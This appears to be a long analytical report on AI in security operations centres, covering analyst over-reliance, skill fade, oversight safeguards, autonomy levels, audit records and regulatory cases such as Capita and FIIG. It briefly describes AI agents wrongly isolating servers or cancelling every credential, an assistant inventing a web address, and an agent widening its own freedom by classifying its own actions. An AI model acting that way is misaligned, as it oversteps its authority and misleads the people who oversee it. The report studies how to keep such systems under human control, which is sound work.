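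The survey asked what people thought they could do, while the trial recorded what they did with one email. Both results may be accurate, since 83% of the control group recognized the planted attack without seeing a verdict. An analyst can have the skill to spot an error and still not look for one. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* adds that analysts most often trust their own judgment over the software's when the evidence conflicts with its answer. That is a good rule, but it only helps an analyst who has looked at the evidence. The same respondents named over-reliance as their biggest worry about expanding the use of AI, so many of them must believe both that analysts lean on AI too much and that they themselves would catch its mistakes.

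Few SOCs have organized how they check AI results. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In the rest, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026), analysts use the tools case by case, with no shared rules for checking the results. Managers there have no record of which verdicts anyone questioned, and if an attack gets through, the analyst named on the ticket is the easiest person to blame.

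Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err toward false positives and leave the final check to people. This is reasonable, because a person at least sees a false positive. But the aware group in the trial confirmed 54% of the false alarms, so a model tuned this way would lead people to delete some harmless emails and lock some innocent accounts. It would also lengthen the queue that automation was supposed to shorten.

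### Skills that fade without use

Engineers in other industries faced this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed plants where computers ran the normal process and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Designers automate because people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that were too difficult to automate. Bainbridge thought this arrangement undermined itself in several ways.

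Operators lose practice, and knowledge they seldom use becomes harder to recall. They develop that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be inexperienced when an emergency calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

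Watching for rare faults is hard in itself. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people lose focus after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A SOC that makes analysts click "reviewed" on each closed alert has the same problem.

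Some of this applies to SOCs better than the rest. Unlike an operator who must steady a chemical reactor within seconds, an analyst can reopen a closed alert the next day, as long as the SOC keeps the records. Bainbridge also argued that nobody can check a computer whose decisions are beyond human judgment. Triage has not reached that point, since an experienced analyst can usually work out what happened in a single alert. Checking is hard because there are too many alerts and almost all of the closures are correct.

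Loss of practice does affect how well staff can oversee the system. The earlier estimate that 26 analysts could handle a quarter of the alerts during an outage assumed they still worked at their old speed. In a live intrusion, a senior analyst may know the case only through the software's summary. D'Hoinne and Shoard warn that senior analysts already receive more events that software has processed in advance, with less explanation of how it reached its conclusions.

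Direct measurements of skill loss come from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of clinicians who had used AI to help detect tumours. After three months, their ability to do so without AI had dropped by about 6%. Bengio and colleagues caution that such research is at an early stage and that a short-term adjustment is difficult to tell from a lasting loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and notes that experts also over-rely on AI, especially on tasks slightly outside their specialty. Such tasks are common in a SOC, where the same analyst may investigate a laptop in the morning and a cloud database in the afternoon.

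Most of the evidence from security teams is opinion. In the Swimlane survey, 24% of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills. They were about as satisfied with their jobs as those who said it had helped them learn (91% and 92%), so a manager who relies on a staff satisfaction survey won't notice the problem. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Pete Shoard of Gartner forecasts that 75% of SOC teams will see their foundational analysis skills erode by 2030. Shoard doesn't say how Gartner produced the figure or how much decline would count as erosion, so it can't be treated as a measurement. Shoard also expects expertise to become concentrated at vendors and outside providers, which would leave their clients less able to judge the service they buy.

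Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. At the university SOC described earlier, Banstola and colleagues gave their AI tool only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, and told them to treat its output as support for their own decisions. Those analysts recognized a harmless Cloudflare tunnel because they had handled such alerts by hand. Beginners who start after routine alerts are automated may not know enough to disagree with the tool.

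### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Much of the advice on over-reliance amounts to telling analysts to stay alert. Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners recommend more safeguards than they use. Almost all of the practitioners suggested connecting the model to the company's own documents to reduce its mistakes, but only one reported doing so. The evidence for the measures below varies considerably.

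**Deciding before seeing the verdict.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes experiments outside security in which people relied less on a wrong recommendation if they had to commit to their own answer first. The phishing trial is consistent with this, since the control group, which never saw a verdict, caught 83% of the planted attacks.

Rechecks take longer when the verdict is hidden. Analysts without the agent took about a third longer over a harmless email, so the hours needed for 45 rechecks a day with the verdict visible would cover about 34 without it. But 34 checks with an 83% detection rate find slightly more than 45 checks with a 54% rate (the equivalent of 28 perfect checks instead of 24). Hiding the verdict would also cause more false alarms. The control group wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails and the aware group 14%, so the SOC would have about 12 mistaken flags a day to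 sort out instead of six. The extra detection seems worth the extra false alarms, though the rates come from phishing emails and may differ for other alerts.

**Planted test alerts.** A SOC can test its reviewers as Bono tested the participants, by staging an attack, marking it as closed, and seeing whether the reviewer notices. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, called "reliance drills." They cite no evidence that drills make people more careful, but drills measure the catch rate, which a SOC can't learn in any other way. If each of the hypothetical SOC's 26 analysts got one planted alert a week, the manager would know the team's catch rate to within about nine percentage points after a month. At ten minutes per alert, this would take less than 1% of the analysts' working time.

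The catch rate also lets reviewers use the random sample to estimate how many errors the software makes. Suppose the sample turns up nine wrong closures in a year. If it covers 5% of closures and reviewers catch 54% of the errors they see, the estimate is 9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.54), or about 333 errors. With only nine cases, the true number could be from about 150 to 630, but that is still much better than the vendor's figure.

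Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. Planted alerts carry some of this risk. A manager can reduce it by telling analysts that tests occur and revealing each one afterwards, so that nobody mistakes a staged error for a real one. The tests also have to resemble real attacks closely, or analysts will learn to spot only the tests.

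Vendors often present the model's written reasoning as the remedy for blind trust. Mike Lyborg, Swimlane's CISO, told Infosecurity Magazine that the issue is whether analysts "have enough information to decide when to trust it." The evidence is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. Bono planted errors with a plausible reason attached, and 46% of analysts accepted them.

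Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the model's confidence and 71% with a short written reason. Accuracy rose to 78% when the screen showed what would have changed the model's verdict, and to 82% with a confidence bar that opened to reveal the reason. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the study can't show that any of these is better than none. Each person also saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation. Novices tended to accept the fluent written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, who manages software engineers at Palo Alto Networks, still recommends written reasons as the main form of explanation for junior analysts, which conflicts with these results.

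The evidence is stronger for explanations that analysts can check quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. The screenshots that analysts at the university SOC found so helpful reduced this effort.

**Regular manual work.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. The argument is strong, and the medical study suggests that skills fade, but the study did not test whether practice restores them. In a SOC, the blind rechecks suggested earlier for juniors would also give senior analysts this practice.

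Giving all 26 analysts in the hypothetical SOC an hour per working day would take about 16 hours a day, the equivalent of five extra analysts. A large company that automated to save money may be unwilling to hire that many and settle for an hour a week, which needs only one. This is easier for smaller SOCs. A team of ten or 11 that exists mainly to cover two seats around the clock, with software closing 98% of its 1,000 daily alerts, has about 11 productive hours a day left after its casework. Its analysts could use that time to work through more than 35 closed alerts by hand every day, without the SOC hiring anyone.

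## Who inside the organization answers for an automated action?

When software disconnects a computer, it does so because of choices several people made, some of them months earlier and in other departments. In joint guidance, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK list this problem, under "accountability gaps", among the risks of AI agents, along with technical dangers such as software acquiring more access than it should have.

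Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe an imaginary case. An AI agent detects many files being renamed on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, and disconnects the server from the network. The renaming was part of an approved migration, so the agent has taken down a working service unnecessarily. Suppose the server holds patient records at a hospital and this happens at two in the morning.

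### Five people and one disconnected server

| Person | What they controlled | What they probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who set the budget | The number of analysts on the night shift | What the last staff cut saved, but not which software permissions relied on those analysts |
| CISO | Whether software could isolate a server without approval | The general risk, and any test results that reached the CISO's desk |
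| Engineer | How many renamed files count as an attack, and which machines are exempt | How often the rule had misfired |
| Analyst on shift | Whether to reconnect the server | The alert and the software's summary of it |
| Owner of the server | The date of the migration, and whom to tell about it | The migration, and what the wards lose without the records |

The analyst had the least influence, because the server was already offline when the alert appeared. The owner knew about the migration, and sharing that information would have prevented the mistake. But the owner wasn't careless if nobody had asked owners to announce migrations to the SOC or connected the software to the hospital's calendar of planned changes. The CISO has the most to explain, because the CISO allowed the software to isolate servers without that information.

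Kang and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They put most of the responsibility on the organization that deployed the agent, because its software had no access to the migration schedule. They also fault the supplier for not testing how sensitive the detection was to changing data, and the infrastructure provider over log delivery. This helps divide responsibility between companies, but it treats the hospital as a single party and doesn't settle which of its employees should answer.

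*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that people who operate a system know their actions can affect their own future, which restrains them before anything goes wrong. An AI agent has no such stake, so consequences lead to better decisions only if they reach someone who can change what the agent is allowed to do.

Deloitte advises companies to give every significant AI use a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight, and to map who may approve the system and who may pause it. One of the owners should be accountable for the outcome. Deloitte says this should not be the CISO by default, because the CISO does not own the business decision. At the hospital, the head of clinical systems can better judge how long the wards can work without records, and the SOC manager can better judge how much evidence of an attack is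 enough.

A person named to answer for the software's actions can become a scapegoat. Naming one person is fair only if that person sees the software's error record and can reduce its permissions without asking anyone. Otherwise the hospital has decided in advance whom to blame without giving anyone more control over the software.

### Five levels of autonomy

An organization has to specify what the software may do before it can name an accountable person. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars.

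| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Review alerts and respond by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends steps | Make every decision |
| 2 | Prepares the response and carries it out after approval | Approve or reject critical actions |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks by itself | Supervise, and handle uncertain or new cases |
| 4 | Runs the whole process, including recovery | Audit the results and set policy |

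Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond roughly to prior approval, exception handling and later audit. Responsibility changes most between levels 2 and 3. An analyst who wrongly approves an isolation at level 2 has made a decision and can explain it. At level 3, the last human decision was to set the software's limits, perhaps six months earlier.

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

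*A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)*

Here *A* is autonomy, *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is trust in the software, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust is a weighted average of the software's explainability, past performance and certainty. The organization chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A result of about 0.4 to 0.6 means level 2, and 0.7 to 0.8 means level 3.

The formula gives a strange answer for the hospital. If both weights are 0.5, the server gets the highest possible scores for complexity and risk, and trust is 0.7, then *A* is 0.7 and the software may isolate the patient records server without asking. If trust were 1, the risk would make no difference. Doubling both weights lowers *A* to 0.4, but an untrusted system doing the same task would then score −1 on a scale that starts at 0. The formula also leaves out whether anyone can reverse the action and whether anyone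 is on duty to do it.

The examples in the same paper are more sensible than the formula. At level 2, the software begins on its own to isolate an infected machine, but it waits for an analyst if the machine is a critical server.

### Why permission depends on the action

One level for a whole agent is too crude, because the same agent may read logs, isolate laptops and reset passwords. An organization can set a level for each kind of action by considering how far the damage from a mistake could spread, and whether someone could undo the action before the damage spread. Reading a log changes nothing, although it can expose private data. An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop within minutes, but wiping the laptop may destroy the owner's files and the evidence of the attack.

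In a second scenario from Kang and colleagues, the main concern is the extent of the damage. After maintenance, a system clock is slightly wrong, and login codes that depend on the time start to fail. The agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack with stolen passwords and cancels every credential in the organization. Each cancellation is reversible, but reversing thousands takes a long time, and the people who should do it may be locked out too. Kang and colleagues would bar the agent from cancelling credentials across the organization. It could still slow down login attempts or ask for a second proof of identity, but anything wider would need approval from both a SOC supervisor and the manager of the login system.

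Temporary and lasting changes also deserve different treatment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) suggests that a defensive agent might quickly contain an attack for a limited time, while an operator confirms any lasting policy change. It also argues that people must decide beforehand which actions are reversible and which need review. An agent that classified its own actions could give itself more freedom.

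A calculation shows why a laptop and a server end up at different levels. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *H* the extra harm the attacker does while the software waits for approval, and *D* the harm done by disconnecting a machine when there is no attack. Isolating the machine at once is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when *p* exceeds *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*).

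Suppose wrongly isolating a workstation costs $100 and waiting 20 minutes during a real attack costs $5,000. Immediate isolation then costs less on average if the chance of an attack is above about 2%. For the server, where a wrong isolation costs $40,000 and the wait costs $60,000, the chance has to be above 40%. These amounts are invented, and a hospital may refuse to put a price on a delayed treatment. Even for the workstation, a flag from the 99% accurate filter in the earlier example would not be enough evidence, because only about one flagged alert in 100 was a real attack.

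The software can estimate *p*, but *D* depends on facts about the business. *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), an article by the automation vendor Tines carried by Cybersecurity Dive, makes this point with an account used to process payments. It notes that the agent can be right about the threat and still take an action the business never authorized. Before an attack, security staff and the service's owner have to agree on how much disruption is acceptable.

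### Two permissions for one hospital

The hospital could write its decisions down as follows. The numbers are examples, and another hospital might reasonably choose others.

| | Isolating workstations | Isolating the patient records server |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 |
| Limits | Two independent signs of malware, at most ten machines an hour, none in operating rooms or intensive care | No isolation without approval from an analyst and the clinical systems manager on call |
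| Who answers for it | SOC manager | Head of clinical systems |
| Who can undo it | Any analyst on shift or the help desk, within 15 minutes | The analyst and the server team, using steps they rehearse twice a year |
| What reopens the decision | Three wrong isolations in a quarter, a new model version, or a change in night staffing | Any wrong isolation, a failed rehearsal, or a change in night staffing |
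| Expires after | Six months | Three months |

Requiring two signs of malware before the software acts is a sensible minimum, because file renaming alone misled the agent in the migration example. Kang and colleagues recommend the same rule, and also that the software only give advice when it lacks current information about planned changes.

The server permission has to cover the case where nobody answers the phone. If the software isolates the server after ten minutes of silence, the hospital is in effect using level 3. If it does nothing, ransomware may encrypt the records before anyone answers. The hospital could instead let the software cut the server's internet connection for 30 minutes and leave its connections to the wards in place. This would stop an outside attacker from controlling the attack or copying more files, but it wouldn't stop encryption already running.

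A good record can justify more autonomy, but only for actions that happen often. If the software isolates five workstations a week for a quarter without a mistake, those 65 correct isolations are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4.5%. The SOC manager might accept that for workstations. Attacks may require isolating the records server only twice a year, so 65 cases would take more than 30 years. The hospital can only learn how the software handles those attacks by staging them on a copy of the server.

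The expiry date covers changes that no incident reveals. People notice a wrong isolation because somebody loses the use of a computer, but they may not notice that the pharmacy has started running its dispensing program on an ordinary workstation, or that the SOC manager named in the table left in March. The hospital should assign the duty to the post rather than to a named person, and let the permission drop to level 2 if nobody renews it. The extra approvals will soon prompt someone to decide on a renewal.

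### How a staff cut can invalidate a permission

The software's permission to isolate workstations is based on the assumption that someone will reconnect a wrongly isolated machine within 15 minutes. If the hospital removes that person from the night shift, the software will work as before, but the assumption will no longer hold.

Kang and colleagues estimate the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time, using records of how quickly staff acknowledged earlier alerts, whether the override channel worked, and who was on call. If the hospital has two analysts at night and each is independently tied up with another case 40% of the time, at least one is free 84% of the time. After a cut to one analyst, the figure falls to 60%, so the hospital has to make a new estimate.

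They then include this probability in a score for how much responsibility falls on the organization that runs the software:

*L = α × (action outside the permitted limits) + β × (1 − probability of override) + γ × (safeguards violated)*

The first and third brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false, and each organization or sector sets the weights α, β and γ. In the hospital's case the middle term rises from 0.16β to 0.40β, which makes the hospital two and a half times as answerable on this point even though it hasn't changed the software. The score helps organize an inquiry but does not calculate damages, and Kang and colleagues have tried it only on imagined incidents. But the middle term measures a change in answerability that people can easily overlook in budget meetings.

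Isolating the server requires approval from both an analyst and the clinical manager on call. If the manager answers in time on 80% of nights, cutting the analysts from two to one lowers the chance of getting both approvals in time from 67% to 48%. That will put the CISO under pressure to let the software isolate the server by itself, while the hospital has fewer people to reverse a mistake.

Automation leaves fewer cases for people to handle, so a smaller staff can handle them on an average night. But a single faulty rule can cause hundreds of wrong isolations at once, and analysts are also busiest during a real attack. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that the two analysts are busy independently. At Kyndryl, how long an employee waits to get a disconnected laptop back depends directly on how many analysts remain.

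One remedy is to require the executive who orders a staffing cut to sign for its effect on these permissions. The CISO would list every permission that relies on the affected posts, and the executive would either keep the posts, lower the software's autonomy or accept the risk in writing. The analyst on shift would then not have to answer alone for the executive's decision.

### How much autonomy companies allow

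Surveys disagree widely about how often software acts without approval.

| Survey | Who answered | Software may act without approval | People approve or carry out actions, or AI only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike48, November 2026 | 534 security and IT leaders | 53% | 47% |
| Prophet Security, August 2026 | 250 IT and security professionals | 43% | 57% |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | 14% | 83% |

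Strike48's 53% figure combines the 30% of teams that allow high or full autonomy with those that set boundaries for their agents. Kohgadai reports that in the Prophet Security survey, 30% let software carry out low-risk actions, another 13% also allow medium-risk ones, and none allow full autonomy without supervision. Darktrace, a security vendor, found that 70% require human approval. Its high-autonomy category covers AI that acts independently and takes some remediation actions, but a team that lets software block one kind of phishing email might not place itself in that category.

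Some of the answers about autonomy may also describe plans. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports that only 40% of Prophet Security's respondents used AI in their daily work, and 56% were still evaluating or testing it. Either Prophet Security asked only the daily users about autonomy, or some respondents described a trial.

Strike48's figures suggest that the use of agents in SOCs is growing very fast. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 74% of Strike48's respondents had deployed them, up from 36% in May. But Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) shows that the May survey covered only 100 leaders, and that the 36% had agents in production for a single use case. The difference is too large to be chance, though the two groups may not be comparable. Strike48 also sells agents, so it has a reason to present them as normal. *Defenders Reluctant to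 Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that research by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint found only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI.

The surveys are more consistent about containment, the action whose victims are easiest to identify. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in Tines's poll of 70 practitioners, 64% used AI to detect threats but only 26% used it for containment. The sample is tiny, but the gap fits the hospital example, where a wrong guess about an alert does little harm until something acts on it.

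Respondents to the Strike48 survey most often said they would need proven accuracy in their own environment (57%) and a full audit trail (53%) before trusting an agent to act alone. Next came technical limits that the agent cannot exceed (46%), a precise scope for each agent (44%) and a reliable way to undo any action (40%). A named person who answers for the agent was not among the top five. Reliable undo deserves a higher place than respondents gave it, since it limits the harm even when the agent is less accurate than expected.

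Executives may also misunderstand what their software does. Darktrace found that 18% of executives believed their SOC gave AI high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. The gap is small, and the executives may work at different companies from the other respondents. But an executive who doesn't know that the software waits for approval is likely to cut the people who approve its actions.

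The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals for Rapid7, which sells managed security services. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) asks who is accountable when the model misses a critical threat, "and whose job was it to catch that?" The published results don't answer this. Their main finding is that executives were 1.6 times as likely as operational managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their security data. Rapid7's press release (2026) describes this as concern about AI governance, which is a much broader subject. The survey is more informative about what buyers want from providers of AI-based monitoring. Some 55% expect a provider to show how the AI makes its decisions, and 52% want regular reports on its accuracy.

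### Which records can reconstruct a decision

To find out why the server went offline, the hospital needs to know what the software saw and what it was allowed to do. Kang and colleagues list the records to keep for each action:

- the alert and the surrounding information, such as planned changes
- the version of the model, and of the instructions, policies, add-ons and playbooks that shaped its choice
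- the actions it considered, with its confidence in them, and the commands it executed
- any approval or override, and whether the software was up to date

The agent must not be able to alter these records, because an attacker who controls it could then erase the evidence. For the most consequential systems, they recommend a one-way connection to a separate store.

They also propose measuring completeness as the share of required records available after an incident, with 95% as a pass. This is too lenient if every record counts equally. With 20 required records, the hospital could lose the one that shows whether a person approved the isolation and still pass. A better test would name a few records whose absence counts as a failure by itself.

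The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but a log of each query and its result is stronger evidence. Such a log would have shown that the university's assistant invented a web address.

A company that rents its model from an AI provider should save the exact inputs and outputs of an automated decision when it is made. The model's version number is not enough to rerun the decision later, because results can change while the model's name stays the same, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. For approvals, the company should also record what was on the analyst's screen and how long the analyst looked at it, since a click after two seconds is poor evidence of a review.

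Automatic closures need the same records, because no person saw the alert. If the record of each of the hypothetical SOC's 900 daily closures takes 200 kilobytes, a year of records takes about 66 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. The logs may contain employees' messages or patients' names, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

Organizations should keep a record of the permission for an automated action alongside the technical logs. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that this record must show what someone authorized, under what conditions, and who remained accountable at each step, not just that a delegation occurred. Organizations should also keep the staff rota for the night of the action.

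These records let the hospital tell how the mistake happened. If the calendar listed the migration and the software never read it, the hospital should question the CISO and the engineer. If the owner moved the migration forward by a day without telling anyone, the owner has to explain. If the calendar was right and the software flagged the action as doubtful, but the message waited 50 minutes for an analyst whose colleague's post had been cut in the spring, the hospital should start with the executive who cut that post.

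## What do regulators and courts expect of the organization?

Security and data protection laws put the main duty on the organization that holds the data or runs the service, even if it gives the work to employees, an outside provider or software. A hospital can decide that its SOC manager answers for wrongly isolated workstations, but a regulator investigating a breach will write to the hospital.

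### The duty in the text of the law

The broadest requirement is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. The UK kept the regulation, with changes, after leaving the EU. *Article 32 Security of processing* requires both the controller (the organization that decides why and how to use the data) and the processor (one that handles the data for a controller) to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures." What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be.

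The article doesn't mention SOCs or analysts, but staffing is an organizational measure, so a regulator can ask whether a company had enough people. Because the article refers to the "state of the art", the regulator can also ask whether the company should have automated more. As automatic containment becomes common, a company that still does everything by hand may fall below a standard it used to meet.

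The EU's NIS2 directive covers organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Article 21 requires them to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage security risks, including incident handling, supply chain security and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. A company that has never tested how often its software closes alerts about real attacks would have trouble showing that it has such procedures. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so the duties may differ slightly between countries, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *What is a Management Body?* (2024).

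The most explicit rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles*, financial companies that buy IT services "remain fully responsible" for all their obligations. If a bank outsources alert triage and the provider's software wrongly closes an alert, the bank still answers to its supervisor, though its contract may let it recover some of the cost. Article 5, which Hk reproduces in *Article 5, Governance And Organization, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, gives the company's management body "ultimate responsibility" for IT risk.

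The US has no single federal law of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats poor data security as an unfair business practice, and New York requires businesses that hold its residents' private information to maintain reasonable safeguards, including ways to detect and respond to attacks. "Reasonable" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in European law. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers lenders and other financial companies outside banking, comes closest to DORA. It allows a company to hire an outsider to run its security program, but the company remains responsible for compliance.

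Automation can also affect when a company has to report a breach. Under the GDPR, a controller normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after they judge it material. All three periods start when the company learns of the incident or judges it material. If software closes the alert for a real intrusion, these periods probably haven't started, though a regulator can still ask why nobody knew. It is less clear whether they have started if the software flags the intrusion correctly but nobody reads the alert for two days.

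### Capita: one analyst and 58 hours

Capita is a British outsourcing company whose services include running pension schemes for other organizations. On 22 March 2023, an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, describes what happened next.

Within ten minutes, software on the device had detected the file, raised a high-priority alert and created a task for the SOC. The SOC quarantined the device 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert, which was too late because the attacker had taken over an administrator's account in just over four hours. On 31 March Capita learned that it had suffered a ransomware attack. The attacker had copied data on about 6.7 million people.

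The ICO fined Capita £8 million and its pensions subsidiary £6 million, after first proposing a total of £45 million. Capita made full admissions and agreed not to appeal. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists improvements after the attack and support for the people affected among the mitigating factors. The subsidiary was fined even though it was a processor, handling the data for other organizations.

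At the time of the attack, Capita had one SOC analyst per shift. The ICO considered three typical for an organization of its size, depending on how mature the SOC is. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but had managed 19% to 29% each month since November 2022. Its managers knew about the problem, because a request for more funding was made in September 2022 and approved in January 2023, two months before the attack.

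Capita offered three explanations, and the ICO rejected them all. First, Capita said the SOC was unusually busy. High-priority alerts had doubled in March, but the SOC had performed worse in December and January, when there were fewer such alerts. Second, Capita said the one-hour target was an internal aspiration and not a matter for the regulator. The ICO compared it with the targets of 16 other managed security services for similar alerts, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over an hour. Third, Capita said the software had stopped the malicious process immediately. Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers, and the file had run long enough to download two more hacking tools.

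The ICO also faulted Capita for automating too little. The SOC couldn't isolate a device automatically, and its analyst checked incident statuses by hand. The software had rated the alert as the second most serious of four levels, and the ICO found that it should have raised the rating to the highest once it detected the hacking tools. The ICO quoted the vendor's product sheet, which advertised single-click quarantine of a machine, as evidence that Capita could have contained the attack with what it already owned.

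The £14 million penalty covers two failures, so understaffing does not account for all of it. The ICO dated the slow response to alerts only from September 2022, while the weak controls on administrator accounts lasted almost five years.

The staffing finding is harder to apply to a SOC that has automated. The ICO relied on studies suggesting three to five analysts per shift for about 200 alerts a day, or 13 to 22 alerts per analyst in an eight-hour shift. After automation, the hypothetical SOC has 26 analysts, enough to keep about five on duty at all times, and 100 alerts a day that reach them. That is about seven alerts per analyst per shift, fewer than the studies suggest. If a regulator counted all 1,000 alerts instead, the figure would be 67, the same as for one analyst per shift facing 200 alerts a day. Counting only the 100 is fair only if the software closes the other 900 correctly,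 so a company that wants the regulator to count that way will need evidence of the software's accuracy.

The ICO also concluded that a response within four hours would probably have confined the attack on Capita to one device. A company that leaves its SOC empty from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. therefore needs software that can isolate a laptop automatically, or someone on call who reliably answers the phone. If it has neither, its critics could cite the Capita case.

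Rehiring can also count against a company. Capita more than doubled its analysts between December 2022 and early 2024, and the ICO inferred that it could have afforded the extra analysts before the attack. A company that cuts its team, suffers a breach and then refills the posts can expect the same inference.

### FIIG: software that nobody watched

FIIG Securities is an Australian investment company that looked after between A$3 billion and A$3.7 billion of client assets. In an attack that began on 19 May 2023, intruders downloaded about 385 gigabytes of data. The financial regulator, ASIC (2026), says FIIG notified about 18,000 clients that their personal information might be affected.

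ASIC sued FIIG, and in February 2026 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay a penalty of A$2.5 million and A$500,000 toward ASIC's costs. FIIG must also hire an independent expert to review its security and must then carry out the expert's recommendations. The law firm Baker McKenzie calls this the first time the court has imposed civil penalties for cyber security failures of this kind (*Australia landmark penalty for cyber security failures*, 2026).

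The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* (2026) describes a company that had installed detection software on only some of its computers. Nobody checked the software's alerts every day, and FIIG had not arranged for anyone with the right skills to do so. Its nine to 14 IT staff did not have enough security expertise, and their other work left them too little time. The chief operating officer had operational responsibility for security.

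The court's orders allow FIIG to use security staff "either within the organisation or outsourced from a third party," provided they have the skills, responsibility and capacity for the job. Capacity may be the hardest of these to preserve after a staff cut, because the remaining people could be excellent and still not have enough time.

Software that reads every alert would satisfy part of this standard but perhaps not all of it. The agreed list of failings includes never tuning the detection software to suppress alerts that FIIG knew to be harmless, which is an argument for automation. But it also includes the lack of daily monitoring "by a person with sufficient skills, training and experience." The list describes one company between 2019 and 2023, before AI agents were common in SOCs, so another court might accept an agent for part of that monitoring. A company with no qualified person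 looking at alerts would still take a legal risk by assuming it would.

Justice Derrington, who heard the case, did not treat the attack itself as proof of a breach of duty, observing that it would be "all but impossible to prevent every cyber attack." The legal standard depends on the company's size, the data and money it holds, the risks it faces and what it has promised its clients. Complying would have cost FIIG about A$1.2 million over more than four years, or roughly A$280,000 a year. Ten analysts at the US wage used earlier would cost about US$1.2 million a year, so a company like FIIG can evidently meet the standard without running its own SOC around the clock.

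The judge compared the penalty with that A$1.2 million, because a penalty below the cost of compliance would make neglect the cheaper choice. FIIG paid more than twice that amount, not counting its contribution to legal costs or the A$1.5 million it spent on cleaning up after the attack. A court that applied the same reasoning to a harmful staff cut would look at how much the cut had saved, which for a large employer could be millions of dollars a year.

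FIIG and ASIC agreed on the facts and proposed the penalty together, so nobody argued the other side. The case helps identify conduct that clearly falls short, but it gives little guidance on how much is enough to comply.

In both cases the organization's own documents helped the regulator. The ICO measured Capita against its one-hour target, and FIIG admitted that it hadn't fully carried out its own security policies. If the hospital cuts the night shift but leaves in place its promise that someone will reconnect a wrongly isolated workstation within 15 minutes, a regulator could use that promise as evidence against it.

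### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their purpose. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which must, for example, allow effective human oversight. Most SOC software falls outside this category.

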